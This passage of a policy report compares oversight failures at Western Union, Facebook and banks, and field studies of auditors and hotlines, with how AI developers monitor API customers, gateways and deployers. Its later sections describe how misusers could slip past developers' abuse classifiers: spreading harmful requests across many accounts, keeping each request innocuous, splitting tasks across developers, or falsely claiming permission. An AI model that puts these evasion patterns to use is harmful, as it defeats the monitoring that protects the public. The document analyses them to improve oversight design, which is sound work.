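- Fifteen complaints in 60 days require immediate suspension until the review is complete. Five are enough if they amount to at least 5% of the location's payouts. Banks that act as agents are partly exempt.
- Western Union must terminate any location that it finds is, or may be, complicit.

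The order also made Western Union check new agents more thoroughly, require agents to disclose their subagents, and give an independent auditor access to its records and agents for three years. Under the agreement with prosecutors, executives who fail their compliance evaluation lose their bonus. Every 90 days, the company must also report and explain each decision to reject a recommendation to suspend, restrict or terminate an agent, which makes it harder for sales staff to protect an agent with a phone call.

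Fixed thresholds reduce the room for such bargaining, but they depend on victims knowing that someone has cheated them. The New York shops' customers had no reason to complain, because the shops were helping them. A person who gets a model to write malware has no reason to complain either, so AI developers cannot rely mainly on complaints.

Western Union had begun to improve before the settlement. It introduced global standards for agents in 2012 and more than doubled its compliance staff between 2013 and 2015. It neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, but its admissions to the prosecutors cover much of the same conduct.

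### Facebook's app developers

Facebook let outside developers build games and other apps that drew on its users' data through an API. By 2012, more than 36 million of these apps existed. When someone installed one, Facebook by default also let the app's developer collect data about that person's friends, such as their photos and work history. Most of what follows comes from the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the complaint's allegations, but many of them rest on Facebook's internal documents.

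To get access, developers ticked a box agreeing to follow Facebook's rules. An automated tool checked whether each app linked to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not read the policy to see whether it met the rules. The rules also allowed apps to request only the data they needed, but Facebook routinely granted requests without checking whether the apps needed the data.

Once developers had the data, Facebook could not easily see what they did with it. An AI developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control in much the same way. But Facebook could still count requests for data. In September 2013 it audited a set of apps and found one that had made more than 450 million requests, about 33 for each of its monthly users. This does not prove misuse, since an app that looks up each of a user's 200 friends once would make 200 requests. But it raises the question of why the app needed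 the data. An employee remarked that Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason", and a month later senior managers noted that apps were widely misusing their access to friends' data.

In 2013, Facebook considered a plan to ask apps that spent more than $250,000 on mobile advertising with it to confirm that they needed the data, and to cut off apps that spent less. A developer's advertising budget has no bearing on whether it misuses data, though a company may reasonably talk to its largest customers first. The complaint alleges that Facebook also took a developer's financial value into account when deciding how quickly and severely to penalize it for breaking the rules.

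In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting apps collect data about users' friends. More than two dozen developers kept this access after the change took full effect a year later, some until June 2018. An earlier FTC order required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy controls. According to the complaint, Facebook did not tell the assessor that its penalties for developers varied with their financial value to the company.

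The best-known misuse of Facebook user data involved Cambridge Analytica, a data analytics firm. According to the American securities regulator, the SEC (2019), Facebook knew by December 2015 that a researcher had improperly sold information on tens of millions of users to the firm, but until March 2018 it told investors that such misuse was only a possibility.

The 2019 settlement addressed several of these failures. Benton Institute's *The FTC Fines Facebook* explains that developers must now certify that they follow the rules and justify their need for specific data. Facebook must base enforcement only on how serious a violation is. Certification still relies on the developers' word, so the new rule for the outside assessor may matter more. The FTC requires the assessor to gather facts and run tests independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers say.

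### Who held the signal and who gained from delay

In all four cases the centre held a telling signal, whether or not it owned the periphery.

| Case | Signal | Who held it | Who gained from delay | What finally forced action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Requests for cash that nobody could explain | Head office in London | Leeson, and anyone whose pay depended on his reported profits | Losses that the bank could not cover |
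| Swedbank | Audit reports of weak controls in the Baltic subsidiaries | The board, though some graver findings stayed with compliance | The units that served high-risk customers | Television broadcasts in 2019, after a partial clean-up from 2016 |
| Western Union | Fraud complaints listed by agent location | Security, compliance and some senior staff | Agents, sales staff and the company, through fees | American prosecutors and the FTC, and in New York a bank's questions |
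| Facebook | Apps' heavy requests for friends' data | Platform staff and senior managers | Developers, and Facebook through advertising and partnerships | Publicity about Cambridge Analytica in 2018 and the government's case |

The gains in the table are partly inferred from how people earned their money. The evidence is strongest for Western Union, where sales staff argued in writing for keeping particular agents, and weakest for Swedbank.

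### What investigation reports leave out

All of these companies came under investigation because something had gone badly wrong, which can make ignored warnings look more important than they are. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 head offices dismiss a warning about one of their units and the other 100 look into it. If 1% of each group later has a scandal, nine of the ten investigation reports will describe a dismissed warning. Dismissing the warning made no difference in this example, but someone who read only the reports might conclude that it leads to scandals.

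Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Clifford Chance asks readers to judge Swedbank by the standards of the time, because the rules and supervisors' expectations became stricter over the period. But some warnings were clear at the time. Western Union's staff concluded several times during the fraud that the London agents were probably complicit.

Whoever commissions an investigation may influence what it covers. The Bank of England had supervised Barings, and its Governor chaired the British inquiry into the collapse. *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* argues that the inquiry spared the Bank and blamed Leeson and one of the Bank's senior managers. Singapore's finance ministry published its own report, and *Barings Report Attacks 'Institutional Incompetence'* describes the findings as very different in style and content from those of earlier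 inquiries. The Independent reported that the British inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives or rule out that others had been involved, and the choice of chairman does not explain these gaps.

Swedbank chose and paid Clifford Chance, which reported to the bank's board. Swedbank (2020) says the bank did not influence the conclusions, and the report does criticise the board. Gottschalk, who studies white-collar crime, calls such investigations "private policing". He notes that Swedbank's new board used this one to withdraw 26 million kronor in final pay from the former chief executive. New directors have less reason to protect their predecessors, but they may welcome a report that blames people who have left. Privacy and bank secrecy laws also kept the names of customers and most employees out of the report, which makes its findings harder for outsiders to check.

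Western Union's lawyers negotiated the facts that the company admitted in its settlement, so the damaging passages are probably reliable, but the settlement may leave out other misconduct. The government chose the evidence in its complaint against Facebook to support its own case.

The largest gap in the evidence is companies that caught misconduct early. A bank that closes a suspicious portfolio after three months has little reason to publish a long report about it. These cases do mention a few early responses by other companies. One bank stopped clearing Danske Bank's dollar payments in 2013, and another questioned Western Union about the New York shops. Both dealt with the same customers or agents as the companies that delayed, but neither earned the same profits from them. That fits the view that incentives matter, but the two banks also differed from those companies in size, staff and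 legal risk. To find out which controls work, researchers need to compare many companies or branches, including those where nothing went wrong.

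## Statistical studies and field experiments on inspections, auditors and hotlines

Comparisons of many sites are most informative when something unrelated to misconduct, such as a lottery, decides which sites face closer checks. The two groups of sites should then be much alike in other ways, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of the checks. Researchers in India held a lottery for pollution audits. Researchers studying whether visits from head office reduce misconduct could not hold one, so they used changes in airline routes that made some sites quicker to reach from head office.

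### Visits from head office

Outsiders can rarely see when managers visit a distant plant. Managers may also visit most often where they already expect trouble, which would make visits look harmful. *When the Boss Comes to Town* (Heese and Pérez Cavazos, 2020) avoids both problems by using new flight routes. When US Airways began flying directly between Philadelphia and Portland, Oregon, in 2006, the journey became two hours shorter, so a Philadelphia company could check on a Portland plant more easily. The researchers compared such plants with the same company's plants elsewhere, and with Portland plants whose head offices were in other cities. The comparison within Portland matters because airlines may add flights to growing cities, and growth could itself affect misconduct.

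In an article for Strategic Finance, Heese and Pérez Cavazos describe how they matched penalties issued by more than 44 federal agencies between 2000 and 2017 to 423,599 facilities. At the 10,556 facilities with at least one violation, they found that a shorter journey from headquarters reduced violations by 2% and penalties by 23.4%. They conclude that managers concentrate on preventing the costlier violations. Environmental cases made up 10% of violations but 59% of penalties, so a fairly small number of serious cases may account for much of the fall in penalties.

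The study measures how easy it was to visit, not whether anyone did. It also counts only the violations that inspectors recorded, and inspectors are not always consistent. *Human Bias in the Oversight of Firms* (Heese, Pérez Cavazos and Pérez Silva, 2024) found that federal workplace safety inspectors recorded fewer violations on sunny days, presumably because they were in a better mood. Closer monitoring by the inspectors' regional office reduced the effect. Sunshine should not vary with airline timetables, so this inconsistency probably makes the flight results less precise without biasing them.

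Shorter journeys to plants mainly helped companies with weak controls, and helped less once broadband had made remote supervision easier. This fits the Danske Bank case, where auditors from outside the Estonian branch quickly found what local reports had missed, though an earlier visit by group compliance staff had achieved little.

Under strong performance pressure, easier visits led to more misconduct. An experiment at a Latin American bank suggests one possible reason. According to *Manager visits heighten workers' motivation, productivity* (2024), sales of credit cards, insurance and other products rose in the days before a division manager's visit and stayed higher for weeks afterwards. The researchers attributed this more to motivation than to a feeling of being watched. Higher sales are good if customers want the products, but at Wells Fargo, extra visits of this kind might well have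 produced more unwanted accounts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Danske Bank's local auditors worked too closely with the people they audited, but so much else went wrong there that it is hard to tell how much this mattered. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of an auditor's independence directly.

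Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000.

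The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would choose.
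4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The parts support each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with rechecks. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

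To measure false reporting, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to measure the same pollutants at the same points. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, with 73% suspiciously close to it, at between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to roughly 5%.

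Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained above the limit. These plants risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

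A few extremely dirty plants under the old system influence the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

All four parts were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the system switched to it at the same time. The researchers also warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

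Independent auditors in Gujarat could report the truth, but the plants responded mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the findings. Swedbank's auditors reported weak controls for years, but without similar consequences, their reports changed little.

### Auditors of supplier factories

Many global brands buy from factories they do not own and pay auditing companies to check working conditions there. In 2012 a factory fire in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified that the factory met a respected safety and labour standard. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined which auditors report more problems, using 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009.

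Nobody rechecked these audits, so the researchers could not tell how many violations each factory had. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams, adjusting for the year, the number of earlier audits and other differences. The auditing company assigned teams mostly by language and availability, and each team needed a qualified lead auditor. This makes it less likely that stricter teams went to worse factories, but random assignment would have been a stronger safeguard.

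The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The main differences were as follows.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken seven more courses | About one more |
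| The audit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

Experience also helped, though each additional year helped less. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference, so an auditing company would probably gain more from teaching its staff to spot a faked payroll than from hiring people with master's degrees.

The 8% is much smaller than the change in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so few factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. But the two results are not strictly comparable, because Short and colleagues counted violations and the Gujarat researchers measured false readings.

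The weak result for unannounced audits is surprising, because a factory with several weeks' notice has time to unlock its fire exits. This result is not evidence against the rechecks in Gujarat, which were meant to catch auditors who invented readings.

Successive audits also found fewer problems. A factory's fourth audit recorded 2.8 fewer violations than its first, even after adjusting for returning auditors. The factories may have improved, or they may have learnt what auditors look for. The same doubt applies to the better grade that Danske Bank's auditors gave the Estonian branch in 2012. Rechecking a few of the later audits would help to distinguish real improvement from learning how to pass.

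### Hotlines that nobody had tested

Employees often already know about misconduct that auditors would have to find. According to McGraw Hill's *Whistleblower Hotlines Become Big Business in Corporate America* (2025), more than 90% of large American companies offer a hotline for reporting it. The food company Nestlé received more than 3,000 reports in a single year and substantiated about 20% of them, and over 100 employees left as a result.

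In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested such hotlines by contacting nearly 250 American companies with four invented concerns about bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. The companies were a random sample of large and medium-sized listed firms. Soltes sent the messages by web form or email over two months, in random order, and worded them as requests for advice to give companies a reason to reply. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes the method in more detail.

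One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong web page. One supposedly anonymous hotline accepted emails only from employees' company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered said it was a wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

About 10% of companies did not respond within Soltes's two-week limit. The answers from the rest were not always careful or consistent. The bribery question described a city councillor who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, and who might later vote on planning decisions that affected the company. Most companies asked for more information. Of the 46 that gave a definite answer straight away, about half said yes and half said no.

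The 2018 version also reports that 13% of companies discouraged people from reporting anonymously. This was more common at companies that a statistical model predicted would have weak financial controls. Broken channels were more common at companies with strong predicted controls. Soltes suggests that fewer people may use the hotlines at these companies, in which case nobody would notice the fault.

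These measurements show how hotlines work, but not how much misconduct a working hotline prevents. The test also ended with the company's reply, so it did not cover what happens after that. At the security company ADT, according to a forensic audit manager there, more than seven calls over two years pointed to a theft scheme, but nobody investigated them properly. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000, and acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

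The investigation reports show a similar pattern after the first reply. Wells Fargo investigated individual cases of fake accounts, but like Danske Bank after the whistleblower's email, it did not pursue the underlying problem. Soltes's statement that Wells Fargo officers took no steps to follow up numerous hotline reports about fake accounts is therefore too strong.

Soltes also cites the SEC, the American securities regulator, which found that 83% of the people who reported misconduct to its whistleblower programme had first raised the matter inside their company. People whose employers solved the problem had little reason to go to the SEC, so this figure can't show how often internal channels fail.

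### More reports, fewer lawsuits

A head office that receives many reports has to decide whether employees are committing more misconduct or are more willing to report it. Suppose one company has 40 incidents a year and its employees report half of them, while another has 100 and its employees report a tenth. The first company receives 20 reports and the second receives 10, even though the second has more than twice as many incidents.

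Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, looked at which effect is stronger in practice. They analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 American listed companies that used the hotline provider NAVEX Global. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which American law requires these channels, so judging the hotlines by accounting tips alone would miss most of their use.

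The likely explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before they reach a court or a regulator. But hotline use was not randomly assigned, and a well-run company may both encourage its employees to speak up and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Pelletier (2019) wrote in *Whistleblower Hotlines*, on the internal auditors' website, that such systems offer "a clear return on investment", but the correlation does not establish that. It also cannot show what a company without a hotline would gain from starting one, because every company in the data had one.

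Still, given this finding, it seems less foolish that someone at Danske Bank took the Estonian branch's many suspicious activity reports as a sign of high standards. Many reports can be a good sign, but a head office needs other evidence to tell whether they are. At Wells Fargo, the falling funding rate suggested that complaints were rising not only because people had become more willing to speak up.

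### What could work for AI customers

None of these studies included an AI developer or its customers, but parts of them suggest ways to check deployers. If a developer requires outside audits of deployers' safeguards against abuse but lets each deployer choose and pay its own auditor, the results from Gujarat give good reason to distrust a clean report. The developer could instead assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a common fund, and have another team repeat a random fifth of their tests.

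However, deployers pay the developer, whereas a brand pays its suppliers, so a bad audit of a large customer could cost the developer revenue. Western Union had a similar conflict of interest because it earned fees from the agents it was supposed to police. It might therefore be better for a regulator or an industry body to assign the auditors and run the rechecks, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

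Rechecks would also be harder to interpret. The engineering colleges could return to a chimney two weeks later and measure the same pollutants against the same legal limit. A second team could not reread the users' conversations that an auditor had sampled unless someone had stored them. Even with the same conversations, two honest reviewers might disagree about whether a user was writing a thriller or planning a crime. A developer would need to know how often honest reviewers disagree before it cut anyone's pay for inaccuracy. Test requests sent to a deployer's app would be easier to repeat, although the app may have changed in the meantime.

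If a developer sets a limit on abuse and asks deployers to report their own rates, it can check whether an implausible number of the reported rates fall just below the limit. This check draws on the Gujarat findings and requires no new auditors. More accurate reports may change little if the developer rarely restricts or suspends deployers, since the Gujarat plants that cut their pollution were mostly those facing severe penalties.

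Soltes's method would be the easiest to copy. A developer could send test reports to its own abuse channel and to those of its deployers, and see whether they arrive, who answers and how soon. It is less clear who would use a channel between companies. Stubben and Welch found that 92% of the people who stated their connection to the company were its employees. A deployer's engineer does not work for the developer, may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and could lose their job if the developer cut off the product's access to the model. End users may not know whose model they are using. So a lack of reports about a deployer tells the developer very little about how that deployer behaves.

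## What an AI developer can see through each route to its models

A deployer's staff and users may never report misconduct to the developer, so the developer depends largely on what it can observe itself. This ranges from every word on the direct API to nothing with open weights, depending on how requests reach the model.

In the table, a *gateway* or *router* accepts requests from many customers through one interface and forwards them to models from several developers. In *hosted fine-tuning*, the customer supplies extra training data, but the developer trains the model and keeps the altered version on its own computers.

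| Route | What the developer can see | What it stores | Who can investigate | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Requests, answers and the customer's account | Requests and answers, for a period that depends on the contract | The developer | One end user, if the customer tells its users apart, or the whole customer |
| API with zero data retention | Requests and answers, but only while the model is responding | Neither requests nor answers | The developer, mainly through automated checks at the time | The same, and single requests as they arrive |
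| Another company's cloud platform | In Anthropic's case, generally neither requests nor answers | Generally none of what customers send | Mainly the cloud company | A customer's access, probably through the cloud company |
| Gateway or router | Requests and answers, with the gateway as the caller | As for the direct API | The gateway and the developer | One end user, if the gateway tells its users apart, or the whole gateway |
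| Hosted fine-tuning | The training data as well as later requests | The altered model, and data for a period that depends on the contract | The developer | The altered model, or the customer's access |
| Open weights | Nothing | Nothing | Whoever runs the model, or the authorities | Nothing, once somebody has downloaded the model |

### From alarm to suspension

On the direct API, software does most of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that assess text, images and sound in real time, backed by human reviewers. Anthropic's Safeguards Team does this work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that it monitored most internal and external uses of its models and all internal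 uses involving tools. Some customers' traffic may therefore go unchecked.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company responds to suspicious use of the models it considers most useful to hackers. If its software finds signs of suspicious activity above a certain threshold in a customer's requests, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw the customer's access to those models, and further requests return an error message. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask to have access back before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI is still adjusting the system and expects it to flag some legitimate security work.

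Customers with zero data retention go through much the same process, but OpenAI may also refuse individual requests that look suspicious, sometimes partway through the model's answer. A developer that will not have a record to examine later has more reason to act immediately. The thresholds still apply to these customers, which implies that OpenAI keeps some count of the alarms even though it does not keep the conversations. A reviewer will therefore have much less evidence for judging whether the alarms were justified.

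Retention periods matter most for detecting misconduct that looks harmless one request at a time. Danske Bank's later investigators found most of their suspicious customers by comparing records that went back years. A developer that deletes requests after a month can compare only a month of them, and one that retains no data can't make the comparison unless it recorded the relevant features when the requests came in. Retention terms can also differ within one company. OpenAI tells customers with special access to its cyber models to confirm which terms apply to the exact account and endpoint (the API address for a particular function) they use.

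### Routes through other companies

On cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers whose requests it generally cannot read, so it relies on the cloud company to notice violations, much as Danske Bank relied on its branch. A company that both develops models and runs the platform, as Google does with Gemini and Vertex AI, does not have to rely on another firm for this. It may have promised customers not to look at their data, but even then it has records of volume, timing and payment. Microsoft's second review of the Israeli military's cloud use relied on business records like these.

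Hosted fine-tuning gives a developer an unusual opportunity to check a customer's plans, because the customer has to hand over the training data before it gets the altered model. The developer can inspect the data, test the altered model and delete that model. But harmless data does not guarantee a safe model, because fine-tuning on it can also weaken safety training.

OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* recommends open-weight models to governments and institutions whose data cannot leave the country, because sensitive information stays under local control. This also means OpenAI cannot see that information. If a user of an open-weight model turns out to be running scams, the developer can condemn the user and decline to supply the next model, but it cannot recall the current one.

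### One key, thousands of users

Each request to an API carries a *key*, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill. A deployer normally uses its own key for all its users, because the users have no contract with the developer. Unless the deployer adds something to distinguish them, a student asking about chemistry and a criminal writing malware look like the same caller to the developer. A gateway may combine the users of hundreds of apps in the same way. Companies in one corporate group can also look like a single caller. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets a customer's affiliates use the customer's account under one organisational ID, and makes the customer liable for what they do.

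Suppose an app has 10,000 users who each send 50 requests a day, and ten of them are trying to write malware, each sending 20 harmful requests a day. Suppose also that the developer's software flags every harmful request, along with one in 1,000 harmless ones. Out of 500,000 requests a day, the developer will see about 700 flags, of which 500 are false. It cannot tell whether the flagged requests come from ten people or 700. The ten will continue unless the developer blocks the app's API key, which would also cut off 9,990 honest users.

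With safety identifiers, the deployer attaches a different code to each user's requests, so the developer can count flags per user. Each of the ten offenders gets at least 20 flags a day, while an honest user gets one about every 20 days. A limit of three flags a day would catch all ten offenders and, if false flags fall at random, only about one honest user every five days. False flags will not be entirely random, since a novelist writing about hackers may trigger many in one afternoon. But a reviewer can read a handful of accounts, which is hardly possible with 10,000.

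OpenAI gives deployers a reason to use these identifiers. If a deployer supplies none and its traffic crosses the threshold for suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation. If the deployer does supply them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review, so the deployer's other users are less likely to lose access.

The weakness is that the deployer creates the codes. If anyone can open a new account with a new email address, an offender can spread 20 harmful requests over 20 accounts. The ten offenders would then appear as 200 users with one flag each, among nearly 500 honest users who also got a flag that day. A dishonest deployer could produce the same result by giving one large customer thousands of codes. The developer can look for odd patterns, such as many codes that appear only once, but the reliability of the identifiers still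 depends on the deployer's records.

A code also identifies a user only within the service that issued it. Someone banned from one app can join another and get a new code. Two services could make their codes match by calculating them from the user's email address with the same formula. That would help against people who keep the same address, but it would also let the developer follow a person from one app to another.

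### OpenAI's rule for gateways

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's usage policies have required prior review and approval for gateways. The rule covers any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models", but it does not apply to a company solely because its application uses the models for its own features. The same update sets out approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses. Most apps still need no advance approval, which OpenAI stopped requiring in 2022, but exempt apps must follow the rest of the policies (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, 2026).

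A homework app and a gateway are easy to tell apart, but many products fall between them. A chat app may give users an empty text box and pass on whatever they type, with only a line or two of added instructions. A writing tool may let other companies connect their software to it. Both build OpenAI's models into their features, and both let outsiders come close to using the models directly. A service that wants to avoid the review has a reason to describe itself as an app. Its traffic might show that it is really a gateway, because a gateway's customers ask about everything, while requests from a homework app should mostly be about homework.

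The published policies contain the approval requirement but not the duties that come with approval. OpenAI described those in an announcement of 21 October, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists as "Broad access through consistent standards". EconoTimes reports that approved providers must do four things:

- apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards
- examine suspected misuse
- address the concerns they find
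- align enforcement across their services.

A Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), likewise mentions matching safeguards and the investigation of violations.

*OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, explains the duties by a distinction OpenAI makes between two layers of protection. The first is the model's own training, for example to refuse harmful requests, which works wherever the model runs. The second is the systems and people around the model, such as monitoring, logs and investigations. A gateway stands between these people and the end user, so OpenAI wants the gateway to provide the second layer itself.

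The fourth duty may only require a gateway to treat a banned user consistently across its own products. In the article's broader reading, a user banned by one gateway should not get in through another. Separate companies would then need a way to recognise the same person, and safety identifiers provide one only if the companies calculate them in the same way.

The article also argues that the rule conflicts with gateways that accept anonymous customers, such as b.ai, where people can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. The conflict is narrower than the article suggests, because a gateway could assign a safety identifier to each blockchain account without knowing anyone's name. But a banned user can create another blockchain account within minutes, so the gateway would struggle to make a ban last or to investigate who was behind the requests.

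Review and approval also do not let OpenAI see a gateway's customers directly. Danske Bank's Estonian branch could check the unregulated payments businesses that banked with it without learning whose money they moved. The branch saw only payments, whereas OpenAI receives the requests themselves, but OpenAI will still depend on the gateway to say who sent them and what an investigation found. In early December 2026 the rule was about two weeks old, and it was too early to know whether OpenAI would test such answers or accept them as Danske's head office did. The rule will also achieve less if the unauthorised resale market is large, because a reseller that hides its business from OpenAI will not apply for approval.

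Anthropic similarly permits authorised resellers but bans reselling or proxying access by unauthorised means. The ban includes services that send requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making the request. Anthropic also forbids people to coordinate abuse across several accounts or to open a new account after a ban. To enforce these rules, it has to link accounts that their users want to keep separate, which takes more than reading individual requests.

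### Who owns the customer

Some rules depend on who the customer is, regardless of what it asks the model. Anthropic does not offer its models in certain countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended this restriction to companies subject to control from those countries, wherever they operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* specifically included companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic's stated worries included distillation, which means using the outputs of Anthropic's models to train rival ones.

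A new version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the restriction covers any entity that meets at least one of these tests:

1. It is incorporated in an unsupported region.
2. It has its headquarters there.
3. People or organisations there own a majority stake in it.
4. People or organisations there control it.

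Anthropic calls this a clarification of its existing policy, and it does make clearer that individual owners count as well as companies and that control is enough without a majority stake.

The second point matters because ownership can run through several companies. For example, an investor in an unsupported region might own 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The investor's share of the firm is 60% of 60%, or 36%, which is below half. But someone who can direct the holding company can probably direct the firm through it. A test based only on the investor's share could let this customer through, while a test based on control would stop it.

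None of this appears in the requests. A network address may suggest which country a customer is connecting from, and a payment card may suggest which bank it uses, but neither identifies its shareholders. Banks have struggled to establish ownership even though the law requires them to check it and they keep files on every customer. Danske Bank's auditors had the same difficulty in Estonia. A developer that sells access online to thousands of small firms probably knows less about most of them than a bank knows about its customers. It can ask for ownership documents, but a customer that wants to deceive it can arrange to have documents that look in order.

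Checks on individuals are easier. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, describes OpenAI's announcement that organisations must verify their identity before using its latest models. Forrester expected that developers would have to show government-issued photo ID from a permitted country and prove that they belonged to the organisation. It guessed that OpenAI wanted, among other things, to block hostile developers, protect its intellectual property and trace harmful requests to real people.

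An ID check makes it harder to open dozens of accounts, since each needs a person willing to show an ID. It can also give investigators somebody to question. It does not show who owns that person's employer or who uses the employer's product. An employee with a valid passport can verify an account whose traffic comes from thousands of strangers.

For the riskiest capabilities, developers also examine what the customer intends to do. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let customers apply for less restrictive safeguards in those fields. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works in a similar way. Each approval covers a particular person or service, account, project, model and product, and the more specialised models need a separate approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, a customer must also list the network addresses from which its requests will come, which makes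 a stolen or borrowed key less useful. OpenAI does not automatically grant zero data retention to customers with trusted access, so it may still store what they do with a more dangerous model.

### Every word, but not the situation

In some respects a developer is far better placed than Danske Bank's head office, which could not read many of its Estonian branch's files. A developer can use software to read requests in almost any language as they arrive, and on the direct API it does not depend on managers to summarise the traffic.

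But a bank can compare a payment with what it knows about the customer, such as their address, declared business and income over several years. An AI developer usually lacks this kind of information. It often has only the words of the request, and many of its rules depend on facts that the request does not contain. The table gives examples from Anthropic's policy.

| What someone asks the model to do | What decides whether it is allowed |
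|---|---|
| Find weaknesses in a computer network | Whether the owner of the network has authorised the search |
| Rank applicants for a job | Whether a qualified person reviews the ranking and can change it, and whether the applicants know that AI produced it |
| Monitor what a named person does | Whether that person has agreed, as with fraud or money-laundering checks on a bank account |
| Steer a robot where people may be present | Whether a qualified person can stop it at any time, and whether the equipment itself enforces its safety limits |

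An employer that uses the model to rank applicants sends the same request whether or not anybody reads the ranking before the rejections go out, so the developer cannot tell even from the full text of the request whether the employer broke the rules. The developer also cannot rely on what a request says about the circumstances, because a hacker and a security consultant can both type "I have permission to test this network."

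Sometimes the violation has not happened yet when the developer sees the request. OpenAI lets customers use its models to evaluate other models, for instance by scoring their answers. It forbids them to use the scores to train a model that would substitute for its own, even if they first collected the scores for an evaluation. In that case the request is acceptable when it arrives, and the violation can take place months later on somebody else's computers.

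Permission can also depend on the customer. OpenAI grants individual partners exceptions for some otherwise prohibited uses, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with governments. A reviewer who sees only the conversation cannot tell whether an exception applies, so the people who monitor traffic need to know what each contract allows.

These gaps make both alarms and their absence hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that a blocked answer does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules. An offender can also avoid setting off an alarm by keeping each request innocuous. For example, a person planning a fraud might ask one developer's model for a list of companies and another's for a polite letter, and neither developer would see both requests.

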